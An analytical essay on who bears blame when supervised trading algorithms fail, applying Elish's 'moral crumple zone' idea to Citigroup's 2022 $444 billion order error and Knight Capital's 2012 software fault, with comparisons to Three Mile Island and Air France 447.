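# Who takes the blame when a supervised trading algorithm fails

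## Overseeing a trading algorithm, and the idea of a moral crumple zone

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer decides the timing, price, size or handling of orders with little or no human intervention. This paraphrases the definition in the *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank Citigroup, in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial markets regulator, published its findings and the penalty. People still type in instructions, answer warnings, watch alerts and cancel orders. Anyone who enters orders into a trading algorithm, approves them, watches them or can stop them is its overseer, whatever their job title.

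Mistakes pass through automated trading systems quickly. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion, and British regulators later fined the firm. The person at the keyboard is the obvious one to blame for such a failure, but may have had little power to prevent the damage. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for the failure of an automated system despite having had limited control over it. Whether the term fits a trading desk depends on what overseers can do, which changes as an order moves from the screen to the exchange.

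### The path of an order

Suppose a trader has to sell 100,000 shares of one company at $100 each. The order's notional value, the total market value of its securities, is $10 million. The trader enters it into an order management system, the program a desk uses to create and track orders. Before the order leaves the system, software checks it against limits set by the firm. The check can trigger a soft block, which is a warning the trader can override, or a hard block, which stops the order and can't be overridden by the individual trader.

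Suppose the firm sets its soft block at $50 million and its hard block at $500 million. The $10 million order passes both. If the trader types one extra zero, the order becomes 1,000,000 shares worth $100 million, and the trader gets a warning and can cancel the order or send it anyway. With two extra zeros, the order is worth $1 billion, and the hard block rejects it, which the trader can't override. So the person who chose these limits has considerable influence over which typing errors reach the market.

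A limit on each order can miss a very large total. Traders often sell a basket of many different shares with a single instruction. A basket of 100 orders worth $10 million each passes a hard block of $500 million per order, although it totals $1 billion. Only a limit on the whole basket would stop it.

Once the order passes the limits, it reaches the algorithm, which splits this full order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. A common strategy aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the share's average price over the day with each trade weighted by its size. In the example, the algorithm might sell the 100,000 shares as 100 child orders of 1,000 shares, spread over the day. A router, a program that chooses among trading venues, then sends each child order to an exchange.

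Splitting an order keeps it from pushing the price down all at once, but it can also hide a mistake. If the trader had clicked through the warning on the million shares, the exchange would have received child orders of 10,000 shares each, and an exchange with a limit of 50,000 shares per order would have accepted them all.

Limits on order size, which traders call "fat-finger" limits, are standard. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends them in the trader's own system, at the broker and at the exchange. It also recommends price tolerances, which reject an order priced too far from the current market. Exchanges have their own controls on price movements and can interrupt trading, though FIA wants them to do so sparingly.

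At Citigroup, several people had some view of the same order while its child orders went out, on different screens and with different powers. According to the FCA, the firm's software suspended an order when the share price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived, or when orders were going out too fast. A service desk monitored these suspensions and had the authority to release the orders back to the market. A separate team looked for signs of a disorderly market, but its system received only some of the alerts. The trader could also follow the order and cancel it.

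The most drastic control is the kill switch, which immediately disables all trading by a participant and typically cancels its working orders. FIA suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to operate a firm's own switch, and that a trader should not be able to override one that the broker has used. It regards the switch as a last resort, so someone has to judge, while orders are still going out, that no milder measure will be enough.

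Firms do not always write down who holds which of these powers. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many of them an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's internal gateway. But some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned their controls, and some inventories of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. When an order goes wrong at such a firm, its records may identify the person who entered the order more clearly than anyone else involved.

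### Elish's argument

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that folds in a collision to shield the driver from the full force. Elish argues that the roles are reversed in an automated system, where the operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure and the technical system is protected.

Elish makes two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that responsibility is misplaced, because the press and even official reports concentrate on the operator nearest the failure, although designers, managers, regulators and operators all share control over a complex system. The second is that the operator, by absorbing the blame, protects the technology's reputation for being faultless and leaves the people who designed and managed it under less scrutiny. This is why Elish calls the crumple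 zone more than a scapegoat. It results from how people built the system and divided the work, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

Her older example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure, but the valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. A backup supply was useless because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

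Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to what accounts of it left out. The operators had to infer a water level from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout, so they acted on wrong information. Management had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the meltdown, a *Los Angeles Times* headline still attributed it primarily to human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been "a minor incident".

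The second accident is the crash of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that fell into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

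French investigators named a combination of causes, including feedback from the aircraft's systems and poor training. Elish reports that American news outlets led with the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model.

Elish also explains how the pilot comes to be blamed. Under American certification rules, an autopilot is functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Human factors research has found that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, but a bungled handover does not count as a fault in the autopilot, so the only possible failure is the pilot's. This part of the paper applies most easily to trading, because an algorithm that sells a mistyped quantity in even slices has also worked as its designers intended.

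Later court rulings on Flight 447 seem to weaken part of the theory. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, but in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal, convicted both companies of manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Each received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would appeal to France's highest court, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. The claim about misplaced responsibility still stands as a claim about press coverage, since the verdict does not change what newspapers wrote in 2012. The claim about protection looks weaker, because the manufacturer and the airline gained at most a long delay and a small fine.

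Elish's own counterexample to the moral crumple zone is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. She suggests this was because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry, the technician had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the machine clearly failed to work as designed. If she is right, crumple zones should occur mainly where the accident is sudden and public, the operator could see that something was wrong, and the equipment followed its specification. A mistyped order that moves a stock market in minutes meets all of those conditions, while a software bug that sends orders nobody asked for meets fewer of them.

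Elish chose her handful of accidents to illustrate the idea, so they cannot establish how often blame lands on the wrong person. She also says explicitly that she is studying perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and not legal liability. Experiments on automated driving offer some support from outside her cases. They have found that people blame humans even when the system limits their ability to intervene, as *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) notes. An essay on AIhub argues that the concept covers blame after a failure but leaves out the corrective work by which people prevent most failures, work that is then credited to the machine. The same problem affects studies of trading incidents, because a regulator's notice describes the order that got through and seldom the ones that a trader or a service desk caught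 in time.

The main objection is that an overseer can be negligent. Someone with only limited control still deserves some blame for failing to use it. Elish's own cases give some support to this objection. She writes that the pilots of Flight 447 should have had the knowledge and the time to recover from the stall, and more than a minute into the emergency the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet. She also thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

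Researchers who study safety in complex systems would resist starting from the view that an operator was negligent. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that one should generally assume operators acted in good faith on the information they had, and that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. That is a sensible rule for finding causes, but it does not settle who deserves blame, since someone can act in good faith and still be careless. Whether a trader was careless depends on what a competent person would have done with the same information and the same amount of time. A trader who overrides a warning without reading it has been careless, but if the same warning appears on forty harmless orders a day, the firm has taught the trader to do so.

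### The forms that blame takes

Blame takes several forms, and different institutions impose them. Newspapers and company spokespeople can name a culprit within hours, without any formal procedure. An employer can dismiss someone without ever publishing the reason. A regulator can fine a person or a firm, and can ban a person from the profession. Those who lost money can sue for compensation. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which require the strongest proof.

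Different kinds of blame can fall on different parties after a single event. The pilots of Flight 447 died in the crash, so they could be blamed only in reports and through their reputations, while two companies were criminally convicted. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver at the wheel. Elish points out that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reported that Uber was clear of criminal liability a year later. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide.

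*Hero Takes a Fall* (Frumento, 2019), an early attempt to apply the concept to finance, ignores the kind of blame involved. The investor Samathur Li Kin-kan lost $20 million when a fully automated system sold a position at a loss, and he made a legal claim against Tyndaris Investments, the company behind the fund. Frumento, a securities lawyer, placed Tyndaris in the moral crumple zone because it had neither programmed nor supervised the machine and was merely close to the failure. But Li's complaint was that Tyndaris had misrepresented how sophisticated the system was, and a seller has full control over its own sales pitch, so the example fits the concept poorly. It also concerns a company rather than an overseer.

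Some forms of blame are better documented than others. A regulator that fines a firm usually explains which controls were missing and who could have acted. A dismissal may leave no public record, so the trader may have lost the job even if the regulator fined only the firm.

### Four questions about control

Judging whether blame was misplaced requires some account of what control is. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective only with sufficient power over the system and its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. They argue that the first three together are enough to make a person morally responsible. Applied to a trading desk, these conditions suggest asking in every case what the person could see, what they were allowed to do, how much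 time they had, and who had designed the limits and screens they worked with.

"What the person could see" means the actual display when they decided, including which figures were visible without scrolling and which alerts reached which desk. Sterz and colleagues ask only that the overseer know enough to recognise the risk and an action that would reduce it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for managing emergencies, gives the example of an operator without that knowledge, who takes the blame for approving a triage category they had no means to check.

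An overseer needs permission to intervene as much as a view of what the algorithm is doing. Someone who watches alerts but must telephone another desk to have an order cancelled has less power than the alerts suggest. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, because these only seem to give the overseer influence. Hard blocks make trading safer by taking choices away, but Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't blame me* that such restrictions weaken the link between an overseer's actions and the outcome, and can in extreme cases make the overseer a scapegoat.

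How much time a trader has to intervene depends on the algorithm as well as on the trader. Take again the mistaken order for a million shares, split into 100 child orders over a trading day of about 500 minutes. One child order goes out every five minutes, so a trader who notices after ten minutes has sold two or three per cent of the total and can cancel the rest. If the algorithm sends everything in the first second, the same trader can do nothing. Inattention also reduces the time available. Elish cites research in which pilots' awareness generally fell as automation increased, and a person doing a dull monitoring job can notice an error late, with less time left to act.

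The question about design concerns whoever chose the thresholds, laid out the warning box and decided which alerts to filter. Sometimes that person is the overseer. A trader who wrote the algorithm or set its limits had control long before the order went out, and cannot blame a bad screen in the same way as someone who inherited it.

Two kinds of finding would count against calling a case a moral crumple zone. If the overseer could see the problem, had the authority to stop it and had time to act, then blaming that person is ordinary accountability, even when the penalty is harsh. And if the blame went to the firm, nobody shielded the technical system at the overseer's expense, though the overseer may still have suffered in ways that left no public record. Mixed cases are likely, such as when the firm is fined and the trader loses their job. The test in those cases is whether the trader's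 share of the blame was larger than their share of the control.

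## Citigroup, May 2022: one trader, 711 warnings and a fined firm

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's mistaken share sale of 2 May 2022, and each published a final notice, so the public record is unusually detailed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traced the order through the firm's systems minute by minute. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the largest banks and investment firms, covered the same morning and the four years of warnings that preceded it.

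The sudden, public crash fits Elish's conditions for a moral crumple zone, and the trader was partly blamed. But every published penalty was imposed on a Citigroup company.

### From 08:47 to 09:31

It was a public holiday in Britain, but exchanges in much of continental Europe were open. Citigroup had received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares around the world. The deal would leave the bank with about $1.075 billion of exposure to a fall in share prices. At 08:47 a trader in London began preparing to sell shares to offset part of that risk. The trader was on the Delta One desk, which deals in products that closely follow the price of underlying shares, and was working from home that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *The 15 Minutes on the Citi Trading Desk Behind Flash Crash* (2024).

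A minute later, at 08:48, the team that normally monitored the bank's own orders in real time handed the job to another desk because its own staff were on scheduled leave.

To sell an index, a trader has to sell each share in it in the right proportion. The desk's spreadsheet tool for working out such baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader went straight to the order management system and picked a ready-made list, the MSCI index of European shares outside Britain. The trader planned to start by selling $58 million.

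The system had two boxes for the size of a basket, one for its value in dollars and one for the number of index units, each worth $7,684.40. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, where the right number would have been about 7,550. This created a $444 billion basket of shares in 349 companies.

The trader did check the size, but in a field that was showing the wrong value. It normally gave the value of the basket at the previous day's closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed -58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million, and a minus sign on a sale may not have looked odd. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them before clicking to execute.

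At 08:56 a box headed "Trade Limit Warning" opened. It listed 711 messages but showed only 18 at a time, so reading them all meant going through forty screenfuls. Most concerned single-company orders that were worth more than $50 million or exceeded 30 per cent of the stock's usual daily trading volume. The PRA counted 65 messages reporting hard blocks, which appeared in the same list as the 646 soft ones.

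The desk had a soft block of $100 million on the total value of a basket, which the bank called "wave notional". This basket triggered the block, but the software could not fill in the total without the missing market data. The most useful message in the list therefore read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", and it appeared at the bottom.

The box let the trader cancel everything or override the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. The hard blocks still removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second box showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion, and required final confirmation. The trader clicked "OK". Orders began reaching the algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most forty seconds on both boxes.

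The algorithm was supposed to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day, at close to the volume-weighted average price. The regulators' figures show how much of the basket got through at each stage:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered a basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order management system stopped | 58 | $248bn |
| The algorithmic trading system did not accept | 7 | $7bn |
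| The algorithm received | 284 | $189bn |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Exchanges executed before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion. The regulators put the unsuspended orders at $24.6 billion, and the $1.4 billion already sold would explain the difference. The algorithmic system did not accept seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday.

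The algorithm sold less than one per cent of what it received, but this was a great deal of stock for a holiday morning. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The main indices in Denmark, Finland and Sweden fell by between 6.5 and 8 per cent and recovered after about seven minutes, according to a disciplinary decision reported in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. The FCA wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, but the Nordic exchange concluded that Citigroup had triggered it. The bank lost $48 million.

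Several people at the bank could have stopped the sale sooner. Within six seconds, the monitoring program displayed 284 alerts, one for each order that had reached the algorithm, because each was worth more than $25 million. The PRA noted that the alerts could all be traced from the display to a single desk and trader. But the desk covering for the absent staff usually watched clients' orders, and it did not report the alerts or the suspensions that followed. Its staff were busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling. They rang other trading desks and read the newswires to find the cause, although their own monitoring program was showing the orders responsible.

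The team that monitored for disorderly markets received only eight of the 234 suspension alerts because its system filtered out the rest. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had found the mistake, and the sale had been over for twenty minutes. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk program to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal correctly. It should have shown that the bank had $1.075 billion of exposure to falling prices, but it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, in European shares, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order management system, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

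The exchanges also struggled to get an explanation. Nasdaq tried to call the person Citigroup had registered as head of trading, but that person no longer held the job. Nasdaq needed several more calls and did not learn the reason for the crash until about an hour after the trader had cancelled the order.

### The missing limits

The FCA's case focused mainly on London's lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had had one since May 2013, but the bank had never introduced it in the European version of the order management system. In May 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion. That was almost seventy times the order the trader meant to place, but it would have stopped the $444 billion basket before any of it reached the market. Citigroup installed the same limit in London eleven days after the crash.

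The London desk had a hard block of $2 billion on each order within a basket. The mistake was spread over 349 companies, so the average order was about $1.3 billion, below the limit. In the basket the trader had intended, the average order would have been about $166,000. The desk presumably handled much larger baskets, but a limit 12,000 times that size was unlikely to catch many typing errors. The bank cut it to $250 million three days after the crash.

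Citigroup also had a hard block on trading volume, but only for orders sent directly to an exchange. It stopped any order that exceeded 95 per cent of the share's average daily volume. Orders sent through the algorithm faced only a soft block, at 30 per cent. The FCA found that the 95 per cent limit would have cancelled every order in the mistaken basket. Splitting an order up is no protection when the whole order is larger than the market can absorb, though the bank may have thought that splitting made a hard block less necessary for the algorithm.

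Citigroup's algorithmic system was set to suspend an order if the price moved too far. In March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices jump, the desk that later covered the monitoring on 2 May 2022 loosened this control by raising the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed the change until after the crash. During the sale, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. In the PRA's view, the old threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

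A post on the monitoring desk had also been vacant for a year, though the firm had tried to fill it. The firm tested its controls one system at a time, and had never tested what would happen if someone overrode a soft block by mistake and the order carried on into the next system, as happened on 2 May.

Citigroup argued to Nasdaq Helsinki that its later improvements did not prove that its earlier controls had been inadequate. The exchange's disciplinary committee agreed but added that the changes showed there had been room for improvement. The argument has some force for the price limit, because a looser setting was defensible in March 2020 and the bank's mistake was forgetting about it. It has little force for the basket limit, because another part of the bank had used one for nine years.

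### Warnings to the bank

The PRA had been unhappy with the firm's controls since 2018. In November 2019 it told Citigroup that its controls had substantial weaknesses across the firm. In August 2020 it wrote to trading firms generally about the importance of automatic preventive controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades. Three months later it told Citigroup that its preventive controls, including pre-trade checks, were insufficient. The firm assessed itself against the PRA's letter in March 2021, found weaknesses on all eleven points and drew up 59 remedial actions. In November 2021 the PRA found that Citigroup still fell short and ordered an outside review of the technology behind its high-frequency trading.

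Citigroup's own auditors warned in August 2020 that erroneous orders might go through and disrupt the market. They reported that nobody in the European business was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, and they named the order management system that the Delta One desk used. An audit of the Delta One business that November tested 31 controls and rated only 61 per cent of them as effective. Of the 31 controls, 28 were manual.

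Also in November 2020, a Delta One trader closed the same kind of warning box and sent a basket of share orders to hedge a $12.5 million purchase from a client. The box warned that some of the orders would carry price limits. A software update had wrongly applied clients' price limits to the bank's own trades, and nobody had told the desk about the change. The loss was minor, but the trader explained that the box came up frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

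This affects how harshly to judge the trader's actions in May 2022. If the desk had learned to dismiss the warning box, the bank had known for eighteen months that the box came up often. But the regulators did not publish how many warnings the desk overrode on an ordinary day or how many messages a typical box contained, so the question stays open. A trader used to seeing three or four lines should still have noticed a list that ran off the screen.

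The bank had evidence that its monitoring could fail, too. In May 2021, after a software fault disabled several controls, Citigroup sent an exchange more than a million child orders for a single share, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before the bank did.

Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had raised during the four years, and an outside consultant and its auditors confirmed some of the improvements. The PRA nevertheless thought that the warnings made the firm's failings "all the more egregious".

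### "An individual error"

On the evening of the crash, Citigroup announced that a trader had made a mistake "inputting a transaction" (Treasury & Risk, 2022). The statement continued, "Within minutes, we identified the error and corrected it" (Caproasia, *Citigroup Fat-Finger Trader Received 711 Warnings But Approved the Orders*, 2024).

The word "we" is misleading because the PRA found that the trader was the first person at the bank to recognise the mistake, and cancelled the order. Neither of the teams responsible for watching trades had alerted the trader. The bank's account blames one of its traders for the error but credits the bank with correcting it. The AIhub essay describes a similar misattribution of corrective work, except that the credit there goes to a machine rather than a firm.

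When British regulators announced their fines in May 2024, Citigroup again blamed "an individual error" and stressed that the correction had taken only minutes, according to The Stack's *A Citi popup showed a trader 711 alerts*. Yet it had not disputed the FCA's findings of missing limits and poor monitoring. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a spokesperson used almost the same words about the Swiss fine in March 2025, and added that Citigroup had immediately taken steps to strengthen its controls.

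The bank took a different position with the exchanges. In the Helsinki proceedings, it accepted responsibility for the crash and for meeting the required standard of controls. The two positions are compatible, since a firm can be answerable for one employee's mistake, but the public heard much more about the mistake than about the bank's responsibility.

The press only partly followed the bank's lead. The headline *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* (Mellor, 2022) put one person at the centre of the story. On the same day, Treasury & Risk called the crash a setback to the bank's long effort to improve its controls and asked whether markets had enough safeguards. The coverage therefore included the firm's systems from the first morning, two years before the regulators reported.

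A month later, American Banker's *Citigroup's fat-finger trade seen costing bank more than $50 million* gave a more damaging account of the mistake, citing unnamed sources who said the trader had added an extra zero. The final notices do not support this. The trader typed the intended number into the wrong box, which made the order more than 7,000 times too large, rather than the ten times an extra zero would have caused.

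The difference affects who looks responsible. A $580 million order would have passed even New York's $4 billion hard block, leaving only a soft warning that the trader could ignore, so the missing limit in London would hardly matter. Under the facts the regulators established, however, that limit would have prevented the crash. The same article did report that the bank was looking into why its algorithms had been set up to let some of the trades through.

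Speculation also extended beyond the trader. A Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022) linked the crash to a vacancy at the top of Citigroup's Delta One operations, although Reuters had no evidence that the departed manager played any part in the error. Two Reuters sources said that Delta One trading was connected to the mistake but not responsible for it. Both regulators later said that the trader worked on the Delta One desk.

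Even after the notices appeared, Fortune (2024) repeated the simpler story, calling the incident "one of the costliest typos ever" and writing that the trader had typed in a $444 billion sale. The trader had in fact entered 58 million, and the field used for checking the total did not show what this amounted to.

### Who paid

The FCA and the PRA announced their fines on 22 May 2024. Both gave Citigroup a 30 per cent discount for settling. The fines totalled £61.6 million, about a quarter of the European Delta One business's 2021 revenue.

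Two days later, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, also fined the bank's Frankfurt-registered affiliate for lacking effective limits and controls against erroneous orders, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The affiliate had outsourced the monitoring and administration of its algorithmic trading to London, where the person who made the mistake worked. BaFin held that the affiliate was still responsible, as Finance Magnates' *Citigroup Fined €12.9M for Algorithmic Trading Violations in Germany* reported.

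The Swiss case took longest. The stock exchange's sanctions commission imposed a fine in November 2023, and the firm asked an arbitration tribunal to set the decision aside. The firm dropped the challenge in a settlement signed in December 2024, which the tribunal confirmed the following month. SIX Exchange Regulation's *Summary of the decision SaKo VI/2023 of November 9th, 2023* (2023) does not name the firm, but Insurance Journal identified it as Citigroup.

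| Body | Penalty on Citigroup companies |
|---|---|
| PRA | £33,880,000 |
| FCA | £27,766,200 |
| BaFin | €12,975,000 |
| Nasdaq Stockholm | SEK 6 million |
| Swiss stock exchange's sanctions commission | CHF 500,000 |
| Nasdaq Helsinki | €350,000 and a reprimand |

At the exchange rates of the time, these fines total more than $90 million, nearly twice what the bank lost on the trades. Nasdaq Copenhagen does not appear to have published a penalty, although the Danish market fell almost as far as the Finnish one.

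No regulator or exchange appears to have publicly penalised the trader or any manager. That is weaker evidence of the trader's innocence than it seems, because the rules that the FCA and the PRA applied in these notices bind firms, and the exchanges' rules bind their members. The Swiss commission treated the conduct of people acting for the firm as the firm's own, and held it responsible for its trader's "actions and omissions". Under such rules, the firm pays whether the employee was blameless or reckless. British regulators can act against individuals under separate rules on named staff, but they do not normally publish their reasons for not doing so.

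The regulators were restrained in what they wrote about the trader. The PRA called the input error the "immediate cause" of the incident but held that the firm's controls should have prevented it. When the FCA (2024) announced its fine, it attributed the trader's ability to dismiss the warnings unread to "poor design".

Citigroup put the trader on leave while it reviewed the incident, according to the same unnamed sources who mentioned an extra zero. By May 2024 the trader had left the bank, American Banker reported in its account of the fines. The trader has not been publicly named, and it is not publicly known whether they resigned or were dismissed.

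### The trader's share of the control

The trader had enough information to see the mistake before the order left the system. The true value was on the entry screen, in fields the trader did not check. The regulators did not publish the wording of the 18 visible warnings, but most of the 711 concerned orders above $50 million or an outsized share of a day's trading. Neither makes sense in a $58 million basket spread over 349 companies, so reading one or two such warnings would probably have been enough to reveal the mistake.

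The trader's response to the confirmation box is harder to excuse. The box showed a single total rather than a list, and the trader accepted it even though the figure, about $196 billion, was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The broken check field explains why the trader felt sure of the size a few moments earlier, but not why the trader then agreed to a completely different figure.

The trader had some excuse. The usual tool was unavailable, so they were entering the basket by a less familiar route, and the one figure they chose to check had come out right. Someone in that position is likely to treat the next two boxes as formalities, particularly on a desk where the warning box came up often. The design made this more likely, because it produced hundreds of lines about individual shares and no usable line about the basket. Forcing the trader to scroll through forty screenfuls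 might only have made them scroll faster. One message giving the total value would have been better, and the software could evidently add up the orders, because it did so for the confirmation box.

The trader also had the power to act. "Cancel all" was one of the two options in the warning box, and the trader could still cancel the order while the algorithm was selling, though it took several attempts. Nothing in the notices suggests that the trader had any say over the limits. The bank's equity derivatives traders did change the size limit in a different system, used for quoting prices, about 985 times in fourteen months without the approval they needed.

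Nobody forced the trader to deal with both boxes within forty seconds, though a bank waiting to hedge a billion-dollar exposure has reason to hurry. The algorithm then sold slowly enough that more than 99 per cent of the order was still unsold when the trader noticed the mistake, by chance, while checking a colleague's work. Cancelling the order kept up to $24.6 billion of unsuspended orders from reaching the market. The staff responsible for watching for such orders had the same fourteen minutes and received 284 alerts, but they did not stop it.

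The trader was therefore careless, and an employer could reasonably have disciplined someone who confirmed a $196 billion sale without reading the figure. But the firm had years to build controls against an error the trader had only seconds to avoid. Nasdaq Helsinki's committee described the mistake as unintentional and likely to recur easily, and concluded that it was reasonable to expect the controls to stop it. That seems right, because somebody on a desk that enters baskets by hand will eventually type a number into the wrong box, and whoever sets the limits decides how much of the order goes through.

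The official penalties roughly reflect this division of control, but Citigroup's statements mention the individual's error and leave out the missing limit. Those statements did little to help the bank with its regulators, so Elish's claim that blaming the operator protects the system does not fit Citigroup as a company well.

Inside Citigroup, the trader may have taken the blame for other people's decisions. Someone either chose not to apply the New York limit in London or never thought of it, and someone left the price control at 15 per cent. Those people had more influence over the outcome than the trader had in forty seconds. The bank may have docked their pay or dismissed them privately, but in public, shareholders paid for their decisions. Press reports show the bank putting only one employee on leave, the trader who made the error and then cancelled the order.

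## Knight Capital and Goldman Sachs: software faults and the staff nearest to them

In two American failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Goldman Sachs in 2013, faulty software sent orders that no trader had asked for, whereas Citigroup's software tried to sell what a trader had entered by mistake. The people closest to the two American failures were the technical staff who had installed or configured the software and the colleagues who tried to contain the damage. Elish's Therac-25 example suggests that blame should move away from such people when a machine clearly malfunctions. Consistent with that, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, fined only the firms. But Goldman reportedly put four technology specialists on leave within a week.

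### Old code on the eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker in Jersey City, New Jersey, that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The most detailed public account of its failure is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which sets out the regulator's findings and the penalty. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

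The fault was in SMARS, Knight's router, which also split parent orders into child orders. The router once had a function called Power Peg, in which a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the router when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter elsewhere in the router's software without testing whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.

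This did no harm for seven years, because nothing activated the old code. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part, and intended it to replace Power Peg. To identify orders for the exchange's programme, Knight reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had switched on Power Peg in the old code. Any server that still had the old code would therefore start Power Peg when it received one of these orders.

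Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and it had no written procedures for installing code on this router, although other groups at the firm had them for their own systems.

Knight had another chance to catch the fault before the market opened on 1 August. From about 8:01, an internal system responded to orders for pre-market trading with automated emails, and it had sent 97 to a group of Knight staff by the opening at 9:30. The emails referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled", which might have reassured someone who remembered that the firm had stopped using Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them when they came in, and no procedure made anyone responsible for acting on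 them. Unlike Citigroup's trader, who had to click past the warnings, Knight's staff did not have to respond.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders with the flag set to "yes". The router sent child orders to exchanges to fill each parent order, but without a working counter, it kept sending them after the customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

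In the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, but the final figure was more than $460 million.

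Senior staff could see at the opening that something was wrong. Positions were building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring program did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

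The exchange's chief executive said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*. Some Knight employees also sent alarmed messages to managers. Traders at other firms were baffled that nobody had used a kill switch. The SEC later found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

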